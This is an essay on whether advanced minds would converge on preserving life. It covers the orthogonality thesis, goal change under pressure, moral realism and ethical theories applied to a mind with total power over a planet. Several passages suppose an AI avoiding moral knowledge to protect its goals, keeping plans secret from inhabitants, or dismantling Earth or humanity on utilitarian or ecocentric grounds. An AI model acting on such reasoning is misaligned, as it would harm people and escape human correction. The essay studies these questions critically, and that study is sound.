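Müller and Cannon are surely right that an advanced mind could examine its own goals. People do this all the time, partly because they have many conflicting goals and partly because they are often unsure what they want. Häggström attributes human flexibility to confusion. But when people revise a goal, they usually do so in light of other things they care about. A logger who comes to love the forest probably already cared about beauty, or about grandchildren who might like to walk in it. A mind with no such concerns could reflect for a very long time without losing its desire for timber.

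### Minds that change their goals for a reason

Even a mind with a settled goal would sometimes choose to change it. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, whose own goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and reads its code. The kidnapper threatens to destroy it and every paperclip within reach unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it agrees, the kidnapper will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself, and from then on it sincerely wants to preserve ecosystems. But it adopts that goal only because a stronger AI already had it, and a kidnapper with a different goal, such as producing timber, could have made it adopt that one instead.

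Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this idea in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They expect most changes an agent makes to its own goals to meet three conditions: the agent expects to do better by its old goals if it changes, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. In their example, an AI promises to reward a person called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't believe the promise and treats the AI badly. If the AI could visibly rewrite itself to hate breaking its word, Alice would trust it and both would do better.

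According to Miller and colleagues, how much an agent changes its goals would depend on how intelligent it is and which other agents are around. An agent far more powerful than all others has no need to change its goals, and the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. An agent with a few strong rivals would probably change its goals somewhat. In a universe crowded with equally powerful agents, all competing and barely able to survive, each would give up almost all of its original goals. They would end up with nearly the same goals, the ones that best helped an agent survive and influence the others.

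This would be real convergence in final goals, produced by intelligence and competition together. Miller and colleagues take it to refute what they call the strong thesis, that almost any goal is compatible with any level of intelligence in any given environment. It does not refute the weak thesis, that almost every such combination is possible in some environment, and the weak thesis is enough to deny that advanced minds *must* converge. It is also not obvious that this kind of convergence would be good for forests. Competition among equals would reward an agent for keeping its promises to those who can bargain or retaliate, which beetles and other forest creatures cannot do. A single dominant mind, which weaker creatures have most reason to fear, would be under no such pressure to change its goals.

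Häggström, crediting Armstrong with the idea, suggests picturing a mind's changing goals as a path through the space of all possible goals. The orthogonality thesis implies that paths can end almost anywhere. If there were a single moral truth that every intelligent mind was bound to follow, all paths would end at the same point. There could also be a moderate number of endpoints, each attracting the minds that start near it, or no endpoints at all. If there were a moderate number, preservation might be one of them, and whether a mind reached it would depend largely on its initial goals.

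### Crises in a mind's concepts

A mind might also lose its original goal as its understanding of the world changes. Suppose the planner values forest and counts hectares of trees. Later it understands the same land as populations of genes and flows of carbon, with no sharp line between forest and scrub. Its old goal no longer specifies exactly what to protect, so the planner has to decide what the goal should mean. If every mind goes through such crises as it learns, final goals are less stable than the orthogonality thesis suggests, and perhaps all minds would resolve these crises by moving toward similar goals.

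Armstrong encountered a version of this problem when he based part of his argument on AIXI, a theoretical agent with impossibly large computing resources, and assumed that it could be given any goal. A commenter objected that AIXI can maximise only a signal from its senses, and wanting a camera to show trees, for example, is different from wanting trees to exist. Nobody can define a goal about the outside world for AIXI in advance, because its models can describe the world as made of completely different things. Armstrong accepted the correction. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, counts a related problem, which he calls "Tegmark's physics challenge", among four difficulties for the theory behind the thesis, and concludes that the theory is still tentative.

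But losing a goal in this way need not lead a mind towards preservation. The planner could decide that "forest" had always meant tree cover, in which case an oil-palm plantation would qualify. It could instead decide that the word had meant living matter, in which case vats of algae would qualify, or a particular community of species with a long history. Two minds that began with the same goal could easily choose differently, so such crises might make their goals diverge.

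Another commenter on Armstrong's paper suggested that a mind may need philosophical ability to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might reliably lead minds to the same goal. By philosophical ability, the commenter meant the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to state formally. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability would do this if mathematical ability does not. The commenter answered that philosophers tend to dislike arbitrariness, and that an ideal philosopher might judge every goal arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain. Someone else objected that avoiding arbitrary beliefs helps a mind pursue any goal, but giving up an arbitrary goal doesn't benefit the mind by its own standards.

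The suggestion is speculative, but nobody has shown that it is wrong, and the commenter claimed only that Armstrong was too confident in calling convergence very unlikely. Even if the suggestion is right, the goal minds converged on might not protect forests. A mind that wanted only pleasure would keep a forest only if no other use of the land could produce more pleasure.

### Trained minds and learned values

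The forest planner's score is stored separately, so anyone could replace it with another. In trained AI systems, by contrast, training shapes knowledge, skills and preferences together in one large network. Armstrong agrees that many kinds of agent, including neural networks and humans, have no clear and separate goal module. So it is not obvious that a trained system can have every combination of ability and goal. Training that makes a system good at reasoning about everything else might also make it good at reasoning about what is worth wanting, just as we wouldn't expect training in astronomy to produce a superb astronomer who believes that the Earth is flat, even though we can imagine one.

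Training can correct a belief in a flat Earth because the belief leads to failed predictions, but a preference for timber over forests need not lead to any. Training would weaken that preference only if the trainers penalised it or if it interfered with something they rewarded, and a timber company could reward the preference itself. Even if knowledge and values are hard to separate in a trained mind, it doesn't follow that such a mind must have any particular values.

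Heylighen makes the bolder objection that intelligence could not work in the real world without a large stock of learned values, because values determine what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of play, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No mind can evaluate all these possibilities, which AI researchers call the frame problem. According to Heylighen, animals avoid this problem because evolution has given them many partial guides to what matters, such as pain, disgust and curiosity, and language models avoid it by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible.

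He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. If a user asked one to design a system to maximise paperclip production, it would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human writing makes that a plausible next step. He thinks an AI forced to pursue a single goal would be hopeless at it, because even listing the possible obstacles to making paperclips, such as hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, would take for ever.

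Heylighen makes a good case that the forest planner isn't a realistic design, since a mind that acts in the world has to ignore nearly everything and needs some way of choosing what to ignore. But a mind could learn what to ignore in the service of almost any goal. Müller and Cannon mention AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play board games far better than any human. What it learned to look for on the board only helps it win. Heylighen would answer that the real world is much harder than the closed world of a board game. That is true, but a logging company also learns which facts matter, such as which roads flood and which sawmills pay on time. It may learn to notice nesting birds because they delay the work. Heylighen's argument is mostly about what a mind notices, which is different from what it cares about for its own sake.

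Even if he is right, his account gives little support to the idea that advanced minds would converge on preservation. He thinks natural selection promotes selfishness, which is a reason to doubt that aliens would value preservation. He thinks AI systems have no inherent values and take their goals from their users, so an AI would protect a forest only if its users, or the people whose writing it learned from, wanted it to. He also denies that a superintelligence would end disagreement among values, because he thinks having many competing values is part of what makes intelligence adaptable, but humans have many competing values and have still cut down forests for thousands of years.

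The possibility reading of the orthogonality thesis therefore defeats the claim that advanced minds must converge. If a mind could be superb at planning and want only timber, then planning ability does not force a mind to care about forests. Advanced minds might still usually converge, because a mind can be possible even if nobody ever builds it and it never evolves. The arguments from survival, prudence or trade also remain, since they can work without changing what a mind ultimately wants. A planner that wanted only timber might still leave half the forest standing if it needed more timber next year, or if a neighbour offered it 50 tonnes of timber to stop cutting.

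## Could reasoning alone lead minds to the same morality?

Advanced minds might still converge if, as Häggström allowed, there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and feel bound to act on. This argument from moral insight needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on anyone's goals.
2. Greater intelligence gives a mind better access to them.
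3. A mind that grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it.
4. That motive outweighs the mind's other goals.

Even if it is simply true that felling an inhabited forest is wrong, that truth would not stop a planner that values only timber unless the planner could discover it, came to care about it, and cared about it more than timber. The four premises also don't specify what the moral truths are, so minds that satisfied them all would agree with one another but might not agree to spare forests.

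### Is there anything to discover?

The first premise is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes. It is easiest to believe about pain. Agony seems bad whether or not anyone disapproves of it. Parfit held that we all have reason to avoid agony even if we don't want to. He thought it would be irrational, for example, not to care about future pain just because it will come on a Tuesday. He compared such truths to those of mathematics, which are true even though they are not part of the physical world.

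Moral disagreement worried Parfit, but in *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that it would mostly disappear if people knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. Part of his case was that the best versions of three rival traditions pick out the same acts as wrong, so their defenders had been climbing the same mountain on different sides. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them.

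Other realists defend a view that Parfit's account of convergence leaves out. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer side with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in defending act utilitarianism, on which the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, according to a review of their book *The Point of View of the Universe* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when they disagree with others who are just as well placed to judge. In his view, convergence in ethics looks as distant now as it did a century ago.

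Parfit's defenders can fairly reply that no philosopher has ever worked under ideal conditions, but this also makes the agreement he found among the three traditions weaker evidence than it looked. His claim also needs an independent account of what counts as a distorting influence. Otherwise, we and any alien who disagreed with us could each call the other distorted.

### Would intelligence help?

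Even if moral truths exist, minds might be unable to discover them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value*, argues that realists cannot explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the independent truths they believe in. They could say that evolution had no tendency to produce correct moral beliefs, but then most of ours are unjustified. They could instead say that it favoured true beliefs, which is implausible unless somebody can explain how the truth of those beliefs helped anyone survive. Parents who believe they should feed their children leave more descendants whether or not the belief is true. Street concludes that antirealism, which posits no independent truths about value, fits much better with what we know of our origins.

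In reply, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) draws on Sidgwick to defend impartiality. The principle of universal benevolence holds that one individual's good is no more important, "from the point of view of the universe", than anyone else's. Evolution would be unlikely to favour this belief directly, since creatures that cared as much about strangers' offspring as their own would lose out to those that didn't. But evolution did favour a general ability to reason, which also lets us do mathematics that our ancestors never needed. Sidgwick gave a similar answer to Darwin's suggestion that if we lived like bees, a mother would think she ought to kill her fertile daughters. He replied that this might cast doubt on our everyday moral rules but not on so abstract a principle.

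This is probably the best defence of the second premise. If reason alone supports impartial benevolence, better reasoners should be more likely to accept it, whatever they evolved from. Singer moved from moral anti-realism to moral realism, and he discussed that change on a Future of Life Institute podcast, along with parallels between moral and mathematical truth.

However, the principle has very little content, because it requires us to count everyone's good equally without specifying what anyone's good is, as Kahane (2014) points out in *Evolution and Impartiality*. Evolution explains the obvious answer, that pleasure is good and pain is bad, at least as easily as any other moral belief, since creatures that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. So if an evolutionary explanation undermines our partiality to our own children, it also undermines our belief that suffering is bad. Any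 way of rescuing the belief about suffering may rescue partiality too. Two superintelligences could both be perfectly impartial and still disagree about almost everything if one valued pleasure and the other valued achievement.

Crisp also argues that the religious traditions de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite as converging on benevolence, including Confucianism and Hinduism, mostly tie it to roles and reciprocity rather than to an impersonal principle. He suspects that the vast majority of rational people would refuse to accept that they owe no more to their own children than to anyone else's. But he thinks one very modest principle is undeniable: other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness rather than less. He imagines one planet where rational beings throw value away for no reason and another where they willingly sacrifice their own good for others. He finds the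 rationality of the first planet's inhabitants more doubtful.

Reason may forbid pointless waste, but the timber planner destroys happiness to get timber. A principle that applies only when other things are equal does not apply here, because the destruction yields timber.

More intelligence would still remove some moral disagreements. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) treats moral reasoning as a computation with limited resources. An agent can use those resources for breadth, by distinguishing more of the creatures an act affects, or for depth, by tracing its effects further ahead. Two agents with the same values can therefore disagree about a dam because one considered more species and the other considered more years. With more resources, each could consider both, and they should disagree less. But the framework starts from a fixed moral objective, and Kanwal and colleagues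 say explicitly that they are not describing convergence on a single correct morality. It is much less clear that extra computing power would reduce disagreement between two agents whose objectives differ.

Predictions of what a superintelligence would conclude are also suspect because people may attribute their own views to it. In *The Singularity*, a reply to his commentators, the philosopher David Chalmers noted that one of them had imagined superintelligent beings who shared that commentator's Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views. Chalmers joked that, by the same reasoning, they would certainly share his dualism about the mind. He thought they would more likely have insights nobody had anticipated. People who care about sustainability and expect aliens to care about it too should probably be a little worried that they are doing the same.

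### History and a better test

Michael Huemer, another realist, looks for evidence of moral insight in history. Over the past few centuries, societies with very different traditions have abolished slavery, given women the vote and stopped torturing criminals in public. Huemer sees these changes as one trend towards liberal values, by which he means equal moral standing, respect for individuals and opposition to needless violence. He argues that the best explanation is that these values are correct and people have gradually recognised this. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain such a rapid change.

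In an essay from *Better Futures*, a 2025 series by the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give several other possible explanations. The trend may have been an accident of who industrialised first and who won the Second World War. Liberal societies may have done better economically under modern conditions, which might not last. Or trade and the fear of war may have rewarded countries for conforming. People today are also bound to see history as having moved towards their values, because they got those values from it. Values may not even be converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a study they had not vetted, which found a widening gap over 40 years between Western countries and the rest on questions such as divorce and homosexuality.

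Their most important point for other species is that enslaved people, women and workers helped bring about progress by arguing, protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do any of these things, and people kill about 200 million of them every day. If past progress depended on victims speaking up for themselves, it is not much evidence that reasoning leads the powerful to notice victims who cannot.

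Human societies also make a poor test because they are not independent. Their members all belong to one species of social primate, and they have traded with, converted and conquered one another for thousands of years. The Mormon Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government. If a hundred societies share a value because ninety-nine of them copied it from the other one or gave in to its pressure, their agreement is closer to one observation than to a hundred.

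An extraterrestrial intelligence that shared no ancestors with us and had never had contact with us would be a much better test. Microbes on Mars might share an origin with life on Earth, so Aeon's *How the discovery of extraterrestrial life would change morality* concentrates on life that arose independently. The article describes a strong form of objectivism, a minority position, on which any suitably sophisticated moral agent would see the same moral facts and be moved by them. That is nearly a prediction about aliens, and an AI trained on human writing could not test it nearly so well, because it might agree with us only because it learned our views from that writing.

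Agreement with aliens would not settle whether reasoning alone leads minds to the same morality, though. Aliens would have evolved too, so they would probably dislike injury and might well have learned to return favours. The strongest evidence would be agreement about something natural selection does not obviously reward, such as equal concern for strangers who can never repay it.

Disagreement would also be hard to interpret, because perceiving moral truth might require an unusual biology. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* reviews the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's defence of moral realism. It points out that if creatures can perceive moral truth only because their ancestors formed pair bonds and shared childcare, humans may be the only species in the universe that can do so. Wielenberg might answer that any intelligent alien would need a long childhood to learn.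 But that is another guess about aliens, and it would not apply to an AI.

### Knowing and caring

Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motive to do it. If a man said that torturing cats was wrong but showed no reluctance to torture one, we would wonder whether he meant it. If internalism is true of every mind, the third premise follows for any mind that makes moral judgements. Externalists deny this connection and think the man might be sincere but not care.

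Hume thought that action always requires a desire, and his followers use this to explain why moral beliefs usually move people. Most people already want to be decent, so learning that an act is wrong affects them much as a forecast of rain affects someone who wants to stay dry. The timber planner has no such desire, so it could learn that felling the forest is wrong without being moved to spare it.

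An internalist would say that the planner had not judged felling to be wrong, and had only learned what other minds call wrong. The internalist may be right, but the forest would still be unprotected. The problem would then lie with the second premise, because a mind could understand everything about the world, including what every moral philosopher will say next, without ever making a moral judgement of its own.

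In 2010, Chalmers applied this dispute to an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI designs a more capable one. Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and intelligence and rationality increase together, then each generation should be more moral than the last, and the final one would presumably be benign. The designers would also have less control, since a later machine might judge the values they gave it to be irrational and reject them. If Hume was right, a machine could reach any level of intelligence and rationality with whatever values it started with. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. He also notes that Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a highly intelligent machine might lack.

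Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) suggests a route to a shared morality that starts from something even Humeans accept. Knowledge helps with nearly any goal, so every rational agent wants it. While studying the universe, a superintelligence might discover a God or a cosmic purpose, and perhaps that discovery would transform the desires of any rational agent that made it. We can't rule this out, but it shows only that the third premise might be true. The essay also warns that the purpose might have nothing to do with us, and that a machine built to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside.

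A mind might also avoid moral knowledge. Forethought suggests that if moral beliefs are motivating, people may prefer not to acquire them, which may be why people dislike being told how much they should give to charity. The planner has an even stronger reason to avoid moral knowledge, since changing its values would lead it to produce less timber, which is worse by its present standard. It would study ethics only if it already wanted to do whatever turned out to be right, though it might discover moral truths by accident while investigating something else.

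A desire to do good *de dicto* is what philosophers call the desire to do whatever turns out to be right. Someone who wants to help the poor, and also believes this is best, may keep doing it even after she learns that something else is better. She will change course only if she also wants to do whatever is best. Forethought thinks most people today are more like the person who keeps helping the poor.

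The fourth premise is about how strong the motive to do right is, and internalism implies only that there is *some* motive. Wealth might make up for a weak one. Suppose a mind's utility is 100 ln(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is what it spends on its own projects and *y* is what it spends on doing right. An extra unit spent on its own projects adds about 100/*x*, while an extra unit spent on doing right always adds 1. So the mind spends its first 100 units on its own projects and everything after that on doing right. The share it spends on doing right is zero if it has 100 units, 90 per cent if it has 1,000, and 99.99 per cent if it has a million.

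This result is hopeful for very rich civilisations, but it depends on the mind losing interest in its own projects. The timber planner doesn't, so if it values doing right even slightly less than timber, it will spend nothing on doing right, however rich it becomes. The evidence from humans is not very encouraging either. Forethought roughly estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent real return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of those earnings.

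### From my agency to yours

Some philosophers in Kant's tradition think they can do without independent moral facts. They argue that any agent, simply by acting, commits itself to valuing agency, and that consistency then requires it to value the agency of others. If they are right, the timber planner only has to understand what it is already doing, without discovering anything about the universe.

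In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that people need reasons to act because they can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them. They find reasons in their identities as parents, citizens or friends. But an identity gives them reasons only if they endorse it, and they need some such identity because they reflect and cannot act without reasons. So people who value anything, she concludes, must value their own humanity, by which she means this capacity for reflective choice. She then argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. In her view, you can't dismiss a stranger's reasons as irrelevant to you, just as you can't hear him call your name as mere noise.

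The last step is hard to accept, because a poker player can understand why her opponent wants the pot without having any reason to let him have it. G. A. Cohen, in a commentary published with Korsgaard's lectures, objected to an earlier step with the example of a Mafioso who endorses a code of strength and honour and finds in it an obligation to do dreadful things. Korsgaard answers that the Mafioso would give up the code if he reflected fully, but this assumes that the rest of her argument succeeds. David Enoch objects that even if being an agent commits you to morality, you can ask why you should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", something just like an agent but without the commitment. Korsgaard can reply that humans have no choice about being agents, but the designer of an AI might be able to choose which of the two to build.

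Alan Gewirth's version, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), is more like a proof. He asks each agent to reason from its own point of view:

1. I act voluntarily for purposes that I have chosen.
2. So I regard my purposes as good, at least good enough to pursue.
3. I cannot pursue any purpose without freedom and a basic level of well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
4. So I must hold that others ought not to take them from me, which is to say that I have a right to them.
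5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth calls the result the Principle of Generic Consistency and argues that an agent that rejects it contradicts itself. *General purpose intelligence* reports that András Kornai has taken this argument as a starting point for the morality of AI.

Most critics attack the step from 3 to 4. Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something is different from having a right to it, since rights exist only where people share rules that establish them. Bernard Williams argued that an agent who wants to be free need not think of himself as making rules for everybody else.

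The difficulty is that "ought" in step 4 can be read in two ways. It might mean only that, from my point of view, it would be better if others left me alone. This follows from step 3, but then step 6 means only that every other agent can say the same from its own point of view. I can agree with that and still interfere with them. Step 4 might instead mean that others have a reason to leave me alone. Then step 6 would give me a reason to leave them alone, as Gewirth wants, but my needing something does not show that anyone else has a reason to let me keep it.

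Gewirth answers that if I deny that others ought to leave me alone, I must accept that they may interfere with me, and I can't accept that about something I regard as necessary. But I can decline to claim a right without giving permission. A chess player must protect her king to win, and she does all she can to protect it, but she doesn't think that her opponent is wrong to attack it or that she has invited him to. The timber planner could guard its freedom in the same way. Gewirth still has defenders, and Deryck Beyleveld's *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991) replies to dozens of published objections. But nobody has found a version of step 4 that most philosophers accept.

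Some powerful machines might not even reach the first step. Oxford University Press points out that a myopic machine could be superbly efficient at manipulating its surroundings without any conscious goals, plans or values. It would not regard anything as good, so it would have no value judgments to make consistent.

### Where reflection leads

Minds might still come to agree if each reflected for long enough, even without a proof that they must. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, arrive at an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They think this is unlikely, though a surprising number of the essay's early readers thought it would happen.

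They take the optimistic case seriously. Much moral disagreement may be about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. AI could settle many of these factual questions and expose plain errors in reasoning. It could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. Bostrom has compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If he is right, it is unsurprising that they have not yet settled moral questions.

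Present agreement is a poor guide to where moral reasoning would lead, because people mostly agree on things that are useful for many purposes, such as health. Someone who thinks a good life is a pleasant one and someone who thinks it is one in which you get what you want both want to cure malaria. But given enough power, the first might alter people so that they felt almost uniform bliss and had hardly any desires left to satisfy, and the second would be appalled.

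Forethought compares reflection to a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. If each view drifts at random, its expected distance from the start grows with the square root of time, and the expected distance between two views is √2 times as large. A hundred times as much reflection would then leave them ten times as far apart. A realist should reject this model's assumption of random drift, since a moral truth that attracted every careful thinker would pull their views toward it. But the model does show that reflection tends to spread views out when nothing steers it.

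Moorhouse and MacAskill think motivation is the bigger problem if realism is true, because the correct view would probably seem alien to most people. People might also refuse to follow their better-informed selves. You may suspect that after a million years of ethical thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, but still want to buy your partner a birthday present now. Hearing the arguments might not help either, just as explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest might not.

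If antirealism is true, people would not have to move as far from what they already want, but they would have much less reason to reach the same views. To converge, even two committed utilitarians would have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences were best, and on what kinds of brain or machine produced them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give to first intuitions and to simplicity, and how far they were willing to depart from their original values. Some readers replied that after reflection they would still want other people to get what those people want. Forethought compares this to a six-year-old's confidence that she and her classmate will be best friends for ever.

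Humans face all these difficulties even though they start with similar brains and much shared history. The essay suggests that anyone confused by moral realism can ask instead whether aliens and AIs would converge with us, or whether convergence requires a similar starting point. On the random-walk picture, convergence does require one, and a mind that started far from us would have no particular tendency to come closer.

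## If advanced minds agreed on ethics, would they choose preservation?

Even if reflection led every advanced mind to the same ethics, and every such mind acted on it, they would preserve living planets only if that ethics favoured doing so. People who expect convergence often leave this premise unstated, perhaps because the moral rules we know best, such as those against killing and stealing, protect people who already exist. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity. But a mind that follows the Golden Rule treats others as it would want them to treat it, so one that would gladly make way for something better might conclude that we should make way too.

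### One planet, seven theories

Suppose a mind has complete power over a planet much like Earth, with forests, oceans, ten billion people and far more wild animals. It can leave the planet alone, manage it, or take it apart and use the matter for something else. The mind has no selfish motives and makes no factual mistakes, so its decision depends only on its ethics.

| Theory | What matters for its own sake | What a follower would do with the planet |
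|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | The sum of everyone's welfare | Rebuild it if the same matter could hold more welfare |
| Suffering-focused ethics | Above all, less suffering | Change wild nature drastically, or end it |
| Rights-based ethics | Individuals with rights | Leave the inhabitants alone, but not necessarily the forests |
| Ecocentrism | Ecosystems and the living world as a whole | Keep the living world, perhaps without its people |
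| Cosmos-centred ethics | The universe and all or part of its life | Unclear, since it depends on which part |
| Ethics of complexity | Order, complexity and continuing evolution | Keep it until something more complex could replace it |
| Ethics of information | Everything that exists, considered as information | Keep it, unless changing it would enrich the whole |

A total utilitarian wants the sum of welfare to be as large as possible, regardless of whose it is. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, argues that very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people across the accessible universe, so every year of delay loses a great many lives worth living. Baum cites an estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković that each century of delay loses 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes. Suppose that the inhabitants of our planet have 10 units of welfare in total, and that the same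 matter, turned into computers running blissful minds, would support 1,000. The utilitarian would kill everyone to make the change, and would do so even for 11 units, as long as the work itself used up less than one unit.

Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than this suggests. He thinks utilitarians should care much more about whether colonisation eventually happens than about how soon. If the usable resources will last a billion years, a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of the total, so waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of losing everything by more than one in a billion. A careful utilitarian might therefore leave the planet alone for thousands of years while it checked its plans, but the inhabitants would be safe only until it finished.

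Some utilitarians hold a "person-affecting" view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. Blissful minds that are never created lose nothing, so their happiness can't justify killing people who do exist. This protects the planet's present inhabitants but not their descendants. The mind could give everyone a long, happy life, arrange for no more children to be born, and dismantle the planet once everyone had died. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to his asteroid, this plan would dismay the inhabitants. The mind would have to count their dismay against the plan, though it might be able to keep the plan secret.

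Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. The most extreme, negative utilitarianism, counts only suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian ought to welcome a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Most people who prioritize preventing suffering also care about other things and would not welcome such a ruler.

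Wild animals are a problem even for the moderate versions. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. If the cod population is stable, only about two of a pair's offspring survive to breed, and nearly all the others starve or get eaten while very young. Many die as eggs or larvae, which may not feel anything. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1995 that nature probably contains more suffering than enjoyment, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in his model and concluded that the model left the question open. A mind that found that suffering did predominate would see a forest as an emergency. It might redesign the predators and put contraceptives in the streams, or decide that the forest should not exist.

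Rights-based views offer individuals much firmer protection. The philosopher Tom Regan argued that any creature with beliefs, desires and a welfare of its own has a right not to be treated as a mere resource for others. On this view, nobody may kill the inhabitants to gain the 1,000 units of bliss. Regan also thought that people should mostly leave wild animals alone. But trees and microbes have no beliefs or desires, so a follower of Regan could clear a forest after moving its animals somewhere just as good.

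Many defenders of rights also allow exceptions when enough is at stake, such as killing one person to save a million. If Ćirković's estimate is even roughly right, an advanced mind could nearly always claim that enough was at stake. Anyone rejecting that claim would have to argue that failing to create happy people is quite different from letting people die. That seems right to many people, but a total utilitarian would deny it.

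It is also uncertain who would have rights. In Scientific American, Steven Dick describes a "ratiocentric" ethic, which values only reasoning beings for their own sake. An advanced mind might doubt that human thinking counts as reasoning. Philosophers already debate whether enhanced "postpersons" would have a higher moral status than ordinary people. *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing* points out that such debates have mostly considered agents that evolved, or could evolve, on Earth.

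### Forests, stars and information

*Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks at what point in the Earth's past, if any, it would have become wrong for aliens to settle here. Ethical theories give quite different answers. A ratiocentrist might choose a date within the last few million years, when something like a human first appeared. Regan was surest about mammals, so his followers could put the date at around 200 million years ago. An ecocentrist would put it more than three billion years ago, when microbes had formed communities. A total utilitarian would not give a date, because the answer would always depend on what the settlers planned to do with the planet.

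Ecocentrism seems to provide the theory that the convergence claim needs, but it might also justify destroying humanity. The American forester Aldo Leopold wrote in 1949 that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". By that standard, turning Earth into computers would be wrong because it would end the planet's biotic community. But people, who are also part of that community, do it a lot of harm. Baum notes that aliens who valued flourishing ecosystems might destroy humanity to restore Earth's ecosystems or install different ones. Regan called Leopold's view "environmental fascism" because it seems to allow a group to sacrifice its members.

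Owe tries to avoid this by valuing more than one thing. She ranks the ecosphere and its continuing story highest, but she also values the wellbeing of each organism in it, including humans. She thinks humans have a unique role because no other species can carry the Earth's life into space. But an advanced mind could do this better, so it isn't a reason for such a mind to keep us.

Owe also thinks the time for leaving nature alone is over. She wants people to help it by making other planets habitable or building Earth-like habitats from scratch. A universe with many flourishing living worlds would be better than a universe with one. If a mind could create ten such worlds only by using up our planet, an ecocentrist who simply added up flourishing would have to agree to it. Baum likewise concludes that such an ecocentrist would let settlers harm a planet's native life if total flourishing rose.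 Owe could refuse to sacrifice our planet, but only because she puts life from Earth first.

Dick would like people to adopt what Mark Lupisella and John Logsdon called a "cosmocentric ethic", which prioritizes the universe and all or part of its life. In its basic form, it requires us to consider our place in the biological universe in ethical judgements and to stop assuming that only humans have moral status. Our imaginary mind could follow this sensible advice and still do almost anything with the planet.

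In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal (2013) concludes that the ultimate good is the infinite continuation of the evolutionary process. He also defends a "thermodynamic" ethics, which goes back to the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald's rule that we should not waste free energy. In Robert Freitas's version, living things have a mission to build as much complexity as they can from the available matter and energy, so they have duties to avoid harm, to preserve and to create. Killing is wrong on this view because it destroys an organisation of trillions of cells, and burning a library is wrong for a similar reason. An advanced intelligence that held this view would seem fairly unlikely to destroy a planet full of organisms and libraries.

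Advanced minds that agreed on ethics might not choose preservation, because the duty to create can conflict with the duty to preserve. Vidal quotes the physicist David Criswell, who calculated that for every living person the Sun sends 81 million gigawatts into deep space, about four trillion times the 20 kilowatts that someone in an industrial country uses. Vidal thinks it would be good to go to the stars and put their energy to intelligent work, which could mean enclosing the Sun, which warms Earth. Freitas adds that more highly ordered beings have greater rights, though also deeper responsibilities, so an advanced mind might well have greater rights than we do. The continuation of evolution also doesn't depend on any particular species. Vidal points out that natural catastrophes can open the way for new branches of life, as one did for mammals some 65 million years ago.

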